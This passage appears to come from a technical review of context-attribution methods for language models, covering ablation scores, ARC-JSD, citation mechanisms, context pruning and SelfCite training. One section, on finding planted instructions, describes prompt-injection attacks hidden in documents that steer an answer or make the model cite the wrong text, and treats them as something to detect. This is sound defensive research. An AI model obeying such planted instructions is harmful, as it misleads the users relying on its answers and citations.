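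The theorem generalizes this to any feature and any two kinds of behavior near the input, provided the models under consideration are flexible enough, as neural networks are. Suppose a user relies on the score to decide whether a model responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognizing a model that does respond, and specificity the chance of clearing one that doesn't, both in the worst case. Then

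specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test correctly identifies responsive models 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate of correctly identifying unresponsive ones is at most 20%. A coin weighted to land on "responsive" 80% of the time does equally well. The proof changes the model far from the input, which can produce any desired score without affecting the model's behavior near the input.

| Method | What it can reveal about changes near the input |
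|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | In the worst case no more than guessing, and close to guessing in almost all experiments |
| Gradient | Reliable for small enough changes, but can fail for larger ones |
| LIME | Not covered by the theorem; sometimes much better than guessing on tables of data, close to guessing on images |
| Evaluating the model directly many times | Reliable if the output can't change too abruptly, but expensive with many features |

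The experiments used ten small networks on each of eight datasets. The gradient and LIME probably did better on tables because the networks there were simpler.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to sentence ablation, because it assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, and a sentence is either kept or removed. A similar problem still arises, because two sentences can have the same Shapley values whether they repeat each other or the model needs both. A user therefore can't tell from the values alone what deleting one of them would do.

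Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model on it. If each random test has a chance c of exposing an effect, the probability that n tests expose it is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, so when c is 0.1, 22 tests give a 90% chance. For an example with ten features, they calculate that it would take about 20,000 tests. Context attribution is often easier, because two runs, one with a particular sentence and one without, can show whether an answer survives the loss of that sentence. This favors the behavioral view, which treats scores as a way to choose which experiments to run.

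### Tracing a deleted sentence to attention heads

A few studies have connected deletions in the text to changes inside the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, introduced ARC-JSD, a variant of leave-one-out. Ordinary leave-one-out follows only the probabilities of the words in the response. ARC-JSD compares the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, with and without a sentence, at each position in the response, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

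JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If two candidate words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the sentence and 0.1 and 0.9 without it, the divergence is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over all the tokens in the response.

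The published scores can't be plain sums of this kind, because one sentence gets a score of 41.86 for the response "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", which has far fewer than 42 tokens. The ranking of the sentences may still be sound.

Li and colleagues then applied the same comparison to the model's attention heads and its MLP layers, which process each token separately. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the output of a single head or layer into probabilities for the next word, and measured how much these probabilities changed when they deleted the highest-scoring sentence. They tested Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion on questions from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The attention heads that changed most were mainly in the later layers, and the MLP layers that changed most were the middle and later ones.

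To check that these parts mattered, Li and colleagues interfered with them:

| Intervention | Parts chosen by ARC-JSD | Random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Disable ten attention heads: change in the response (JSD), all models and datasets | 2.23 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 0.76 |
| Weaken five heads and MLP layers: answers that contradict the evidence, Qwen2 7B on HotpotQA | 8.2% | 12.7% |
| Same intervention: factual accuracy (F1) | 75.9 | 69.4 |

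Without any weakening, 13.4% of the answers contradicted the evidence and the F1 score was 76.1. With 200 questions, the improvement is about ten answers. The result for disabled heads is also less clear than it looks from the averages. If the figures after "±" are standard deviations, a random set of heads whose effect was only one standard deviation above average would have had a slightly larger effect than the chosen heads.

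In another test, on Qwen2 1.5B and TyDi QA, the parts were disabled one at a time. Disabling parts with higher scores generally caused a larger drop in how often the method found the right sentence. A comparison with a separate measure of each layer's contribution to the answer is unusable as published, because the rank correlations are reported as 6.65 to 8.06 and a correlation can't exceed 1.

These experiments are modest evidence that deleting an important sentence changes parts of the model that help produce the answer. They don't test the sentence scores independently, because the researchers used the deletion of the top-scoring sentence to choose those parts. AT2's success at predicting the effects of ablations from attention is limited in a similar way, since AT2 learned its coefficients from ablations.

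Comparing the activity of the model's parts before and after deleting A could in principle distinguish A-first from B-first. The deletion would change activity in the part of A-first that reads A, even though the answer stayed the same, whereas the corresponding part of B-first would be inactive with or without A. But ARC-JSD examines the model's internals only for the sentence whose deletion changes the output most, and neither of two copies would be that sentence.

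One of the published examples may involve such copies. Qwen2 7B was asked for the birth date of a member of the band Ratata and gave Mauro Scocco's. The sentence with his birth date scored 18.64, while two other sentences that linked him to the band scored 0.11 and 0.03. The model presumably needed that link to choose the right person, but either sentence could supply it. His name may also have already been in the fixed part of the response.

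Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores near zero, the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant. This inference is risky because the scores measure how removing sentences affects the answer, not how the model processed them. The experiments with edited dates suggest that models often follow passages even when they could answer without them.

### How one model decides to cite

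In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what makes it add a citation marker after an answer. They gave it each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

They then applied *activation patching*, which copies an internal value from one run into the other. The outcome was the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence, measured as a difference between two logits:

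score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

If the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −6 with the unrelated one and −1 after the patch, the score is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the effect.

An early layer marked the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this mark over to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the internal values at that word could restore or break the citation. Later layers combined this signal with others. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold together for the model to cite.

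Van Dort and Heuss could also control the citations. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and weakening other parts by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations. The absolute effect was much smaller on 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, where strengthening the same parts by 20% raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

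The internal values at the answer itself were not among the most important for the citation. This suggests that the model can cite a document because a name in it matches the question, whether or not the answer came from there. However, the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't check how much that process overlaps with how it chose the citation. They studied one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

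The study contains no ablation scores, but it shows how the causal claim can hold in a real model when the processing claim does not. Replacing the relevant document made the citation disappear, so the document caused the citation, and an ablation score for the citation marker would correctly be high. A reader might take that score as evidence that the model drew its answer from the document, when it could reflect a matching name. Leaving citation markers out of the statement is therefore safer when scoring sources.

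### Testing the processing claim

Better evidence would come from using the scores to predict the results of internal interventions before running them. Suppose ablation gives one sentence a score of 4 and another 0.2. If the scores describe processing, then disrupting the information that flows from the first sentence to the answer, with the full text still in place, should lower the logit far more than disrupting the flow from the second. A convincing test would go roughly as follows:

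1. Compute the scores for many statements and write down the predicted effect of each internal intervention.
2. Choose the heads and layers to intervene on using different questions, so that the same deletions don't both select the parts and test them.
3. Run the model on the full context, and replace what the chosen parts carry from a sentence with what they carry when that sentence states a different fact. Check whether the answer changes to the other fact.
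4. Do the same for low-scoring sentences of similar length and for randomly chosen parts.
5. Intervene on repeated passages both separately and together, and check whether other heads take over.

For A-first, replacing what the program carries from A would change the answer, but replacing what it carries from B would not. The linear fit's equal scores for A and B would therefore correctly fail this test. ContextCite might pass it on documents that state each fact once, because there are fewer backups.

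Information from a sentence can reach the answer indirectly. In van Dort and Heuss's experiments, information about the document had already reached a word in the question, so cutting the answer's direct attention to the document could have missed that route. A negative result would therefore be hard to interpret unless the researchers had also accounted for indirect routes.

Neither Li and colleagues nor van Dort and Heuss ran a test of this kind. The test requires access to the model's activations, so only the developer of a closed model could test the processing claim. Its users can test the prediction and causal claims if they can measure the statement's probability.

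## What the scores can be used for

Attribution scores can be useful even if nobody has tested whether they describe the model's internal processing, as long as they have the property each use requires. Some uses only require the right sources to rank at the top. Others require the sizes of the scores to be accurate, or a score of zero to mean that the source made no difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three uses of ContextCite: checking an answer, improving it, and finding malicious text in the context. A fourth use, training models to cite their sources, followed in 2025.

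### Checking a statement against its top sources

If the sentences that led to a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic check and tested it with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

1. The model reads the full context and answers the question in a word or short phrase.
2. ContextCite scores the context's sentences with 256 ablations.
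3. The model merges the question and its answer into a single statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris".
4. The model reads only the top-scoring sentences and answers yes or no to whether the statement follows from them. The probability of "yes" is the verification score.

For HotpotQA, they supplied the whole of each document that contained a top sentence, so the model also saw the text around it.

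They used the AUROC to measure how well this score separates correct answers from wrong ones. On both datasets, the AUROC was substantially higher with the top sources than with the whole context. They published the values only as charts.

The only comparison was with the whole context, so the gain may come partly from giving the model less to read. One could test this by giving the model the same number of sentences, chosen by a keyword search instead.

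The check works only if the sentences behind the answer are among the few with the highest scores, but their order within that group and their exact scores don't matter. Repeated facts do little harm, since any one copy is enough to support the statement. A bigger problem arises when the model could answer from prior knowledge. All the scores may then be close to zero and the top sentences may be irrelevant, in which case the check rejects a correct answer.

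Llama-3-8B both writes the answer and checks it. It misread the McMurdo sentence when it gave −26 °C as a January temperature, and it could misread it again when checking. A person or a stronger model would be a safer checker.

### Answering again from less text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer the question again from the top-scoring sources alone. They kept between 2 and 16 sources for HotpotQA and between 8 and 128 sentences for Natural Questions. Llama-3-8B's average F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose on both datasets. Keeping 128 sentences removes little from the Natural Questions articles, because they average 103 sentences.

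Keeping only the sentences a model relied on can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that this won't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences, but it can if the model found the right ones and misread them because of irrelevant text nearby. The Antarctic answer is probably an error of the second kind, since the correct January figure is in a top-scoring sentence.

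This procedure can't save computation, because it needs a full answer and 256 ablations before it can shorten the context. *Shapley Context Pruning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2026, avoids this by scoring the sentences before the model answers. A three-million-parameter network estimates how useful a set of sentences is for a question, and the method uses these estimates to approximate each sentence's Shapley value from 50 random orderings of the sentences. The network was trained on sentences that people had marked as supporting evidence, so its scores estimate what should help any model, not what a given model used.

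The researchers tested the method on questions that require several facts, and GPT-5.4 wrote the answers. The table gives the F1 scores for the full context and for three pruning methods that each kept about half of the text. Provence is another trained pruning model.

| Dataset | Full context | Shapley Context Pruning | Provence | Word search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.845 | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.791 |
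| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| MuSiQue | 0.662 | 0.585 | 0.590 | 0.482 |

Pruning lowered the score in every case, though only slightly for the best method on the first two datasets. The MuSiQue figure comes from the best of four versions of the method. Harsher pruning lowered scores much more, to 0.683 on HotpotQA with 7% of the text left.

A second test on HotpotQA, with GPT-5.4 grading the answers, looks more favorable. Pruning raised the grades of all four models, for example from 0.758 to 0.851 for Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-5.4's own grade rose from 0.589 to 0.734 even when the researchers removed half the text at random, which suggests something was wrong with the grade for the full context. They also ran each test only once. On CL-Bench, a long-context benchmark, four of five models passed fewer tasks after pruning, and the fifth barely improved.

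There is good evidence that pruning improves answers for Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, and mixed evidence for newer models. Newer models may be harder to distract, but the two studies also chose sentences differently, and *Shapley Context Pruning* did not include ContextCite in its comparisons.

Pruning requires every necessary sentence to rank above the cutoff. The sizes of the scores don't matter, because multiplying them all by ten would keep the same sentences. Leave-one-out is risky here because it gives repeated facts near-zero scores, which could lead to every copy being deleted. *Shapley Context Pruning* reports that leave-one-out did well on its benchmarks but warns that real search results may contain duplicates.

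### Finding planted instructions

The scores can help find instructions that someone planted in a web page or document to change a model's answer. If the instructions work, they caused the answer, so they should get a high score. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

That figure combines three test sets of very different sizes. In the largest, which used Llama-3-8B, the planted text ranked first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. The other two used Phi-3-mini and had only about 20 examples each. In those, the planted text ranked first in 90% and 85% of cases.

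ContextCite sometimes failed to rank a planted instruction first when the instruction changed only part of the answer. In one case, the instruction was to mention a particular version of pool in a reply about a Japanese player. Most of the reply came from the article, and the instruction ranked second or third. Scoring only the phrase about that version of pool might have put the instruction first.

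These results don't show how well ContextCite can tell whether a document contains an attack. It always ranks some sentence first, even in a harmless document, so a person still has to read what it flags. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, the top-ranked sentence was one from the article itself, about a protester's death. The model refused even without the planted text, so that sentence probably did cause the refusal, but it wasn't malicious.

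A person who reads the three highest-scoring sentences can spot planted text if it ranks among them. An automatic alarm would also need scores that are comparable across answers, so that one threshold could work for all of them. ContextCite's scores grow with the length of the statement, so a single threshold would flag far more long answers than short ones.

Repetition is again a weakness. In an example from *TracLLM*, a planted instruction tells the model to answer with a certain release date, and a legitimate article in the context gives the same date. Leave-one-out then gives both texts a low score. *TracLLM* also found that asking the model to cite its sources is unreliable here, because planted instructions can make it cite the wrong text. Ablation has an advantage for this use because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its sources. With its own search method, *TracLLM*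 found 89% of the planted texts in one test on Natural Questions.

### Training models to cite

A model that writes its own citations needs no ablations when it answers, but someone has to teach it which sentences to cite. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used ablation to produce the training signal, so they didn't need people to label good citations at this stage. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, they measure two effects:

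drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

As in the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, the drop shows whether the model needs the cited sentences and the hold shows whether they are enough. The reward is the sum of the two, in which the full-context terms cancel:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The earlier bridge example, in which A and B both give the opening date and C identifies the bridge, produces these rewards for the answer "1932":

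| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |

A reader needs only A and C, but the reward is higher for citing both copies of the date and highest for citing the whole context. Because the reward favors long citations, Chuang and colleagues reject any citation of more than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence.

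The researchers started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite on 45,000 examples. For each statement it wrote, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used preference training on 2,000 questions to teach the model to favor these improved citations over its original ones. Because the improved citations tended to be longer, the researchers padded shorter originals with random nearby sentences so that the model couldn't simply learn to cite more.

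On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

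The training left the accuracy of the answers almost unchanged. On HotpotQA, choosing by the drop alone raised the citation score from 64.1 to 66.6, choosing by the hold alone raised it to 67.0, and using both raised it to 68.8. Always picking the longest citation gave 65.1, so length explains only a small part of the gain. Leaving out the padding during training lowered the score to 60.5 and made the citations much longer. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 also led to long citations and erased nearly all of the improvement.

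The results don't show that the model relied on the cited passages, because GPT-4o judged whether those passages supported the answer. The test also disadvantages ContextCite, which isn't designed to find supporting passages.

Rewards of this kind might also make models cite more of what they use. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) tested one model by changing a value in a passage and checking whether the statement changed. Only 1.5% of the model's citations pointed to passages it hadn't used in this sense, but it left 20.7% of the passages it had used uncited. The uncited passages often linked two facts, for example by naming the person another passage describes. Removing such a passage makes the answer less likely, so a removal reward would favor citing it.

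### Rewards for facts the model already knows

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, published in July 2026, Trinh and colleagues object to treating removal effects as direct evidence, and give SelfCite's reward as an example. Under that reward, citing a sentence earns little if the model already learned the same information in training. The researchers base their objection on their experiments with attribution scores, and did not train or test a model with this reward.

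The tower example shows how much this matters. Suppose the context has only two sentences, one with the opening date and one about the tower's paint, and the paint sentence has no effect on the answer:

| Sentence cited | Eiffel Tower | Varnholt Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 0.03 | 4.58 |
| Paint | −0.03 | −4.58 |

For the Eiffel Tower, the reward is still higher for the right sentence, but only by 0.06, so a slight reaction to the missing text could reverse the order. Preference training makes such errors more harmful because it records only which citation scored higher, so a nearly random choice counts as much as a clear one.

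The signal is therefore weak for facts the model already knows, as the objection says, but this doesn't mean it consistently teaches the wrong citation. Clear examples could still teach the model what a good citation looks like, and the model could then apply this to facts it knows. The results for Jevidence, which learned from leave-one-out scores, make this plausible. On 20 of the 24 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, its top choice was a human-marked passage more often than leave-one-out's top choice was. It also beat leave-one-out on questions that the model had answered incorrectly. However, Jevidence learns how to weight attention, which is much simpler than learning to write citations.

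Researchers could settle this by training a model with SelfCite's reward and comparing its citations for facts it knew with its citations for facts it didn't. Until then, developers could exclude from the training data any statement that stays almost as probable without the context.

For training, the reward has to rank the possible citations for a statement correctly, which it can do reliably only when their rewards differ by a clear margin. Using the reward to decide whether to cite anything at all would also require zero to have a clear meaning, but a reward near zero is as ambiguous as a low attribution score.

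### What to report with the scores

Readers can't judge a list of scores without knowing how someone produced it. A short report should give:

1. **Units.** State the model, the statement, the size of the sources and any text exempt from removal, such as titles or instructions.
2. **Removal method.** State whether removed sources were deleted or replaced, and whether the scores measure log-probabilities, logits or the similarity of new answers.
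3. **Number of ablations.** Include the chance of removing each source and the strength of any penalty.
4. **Held-out fit.** Give R² or the rank correlation on ablations that played no part in the fit, along with the number of those ablations.
5. **Repeat-run agreement.** State how many of the top sources two batches with different random seeds have in common.
6. **No-context baseline.** Give the probability of the statement with the full context and with none of it.

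For the Varnholt Tower, with invented figures for a longer document, the report could read: "We scored 40 sentences for the statement '1889'. Each ablation deleted each sentence with a probability of one half, and the scores are logit weights from LASSO with a penalty of 0.01. We ran two batches of 32 ablations, and R² was 0.88 on 20 others. The two batches share two of their top three sentences, including the first. The probability of '1889' was 0.98 with the context and 0.01 without it."
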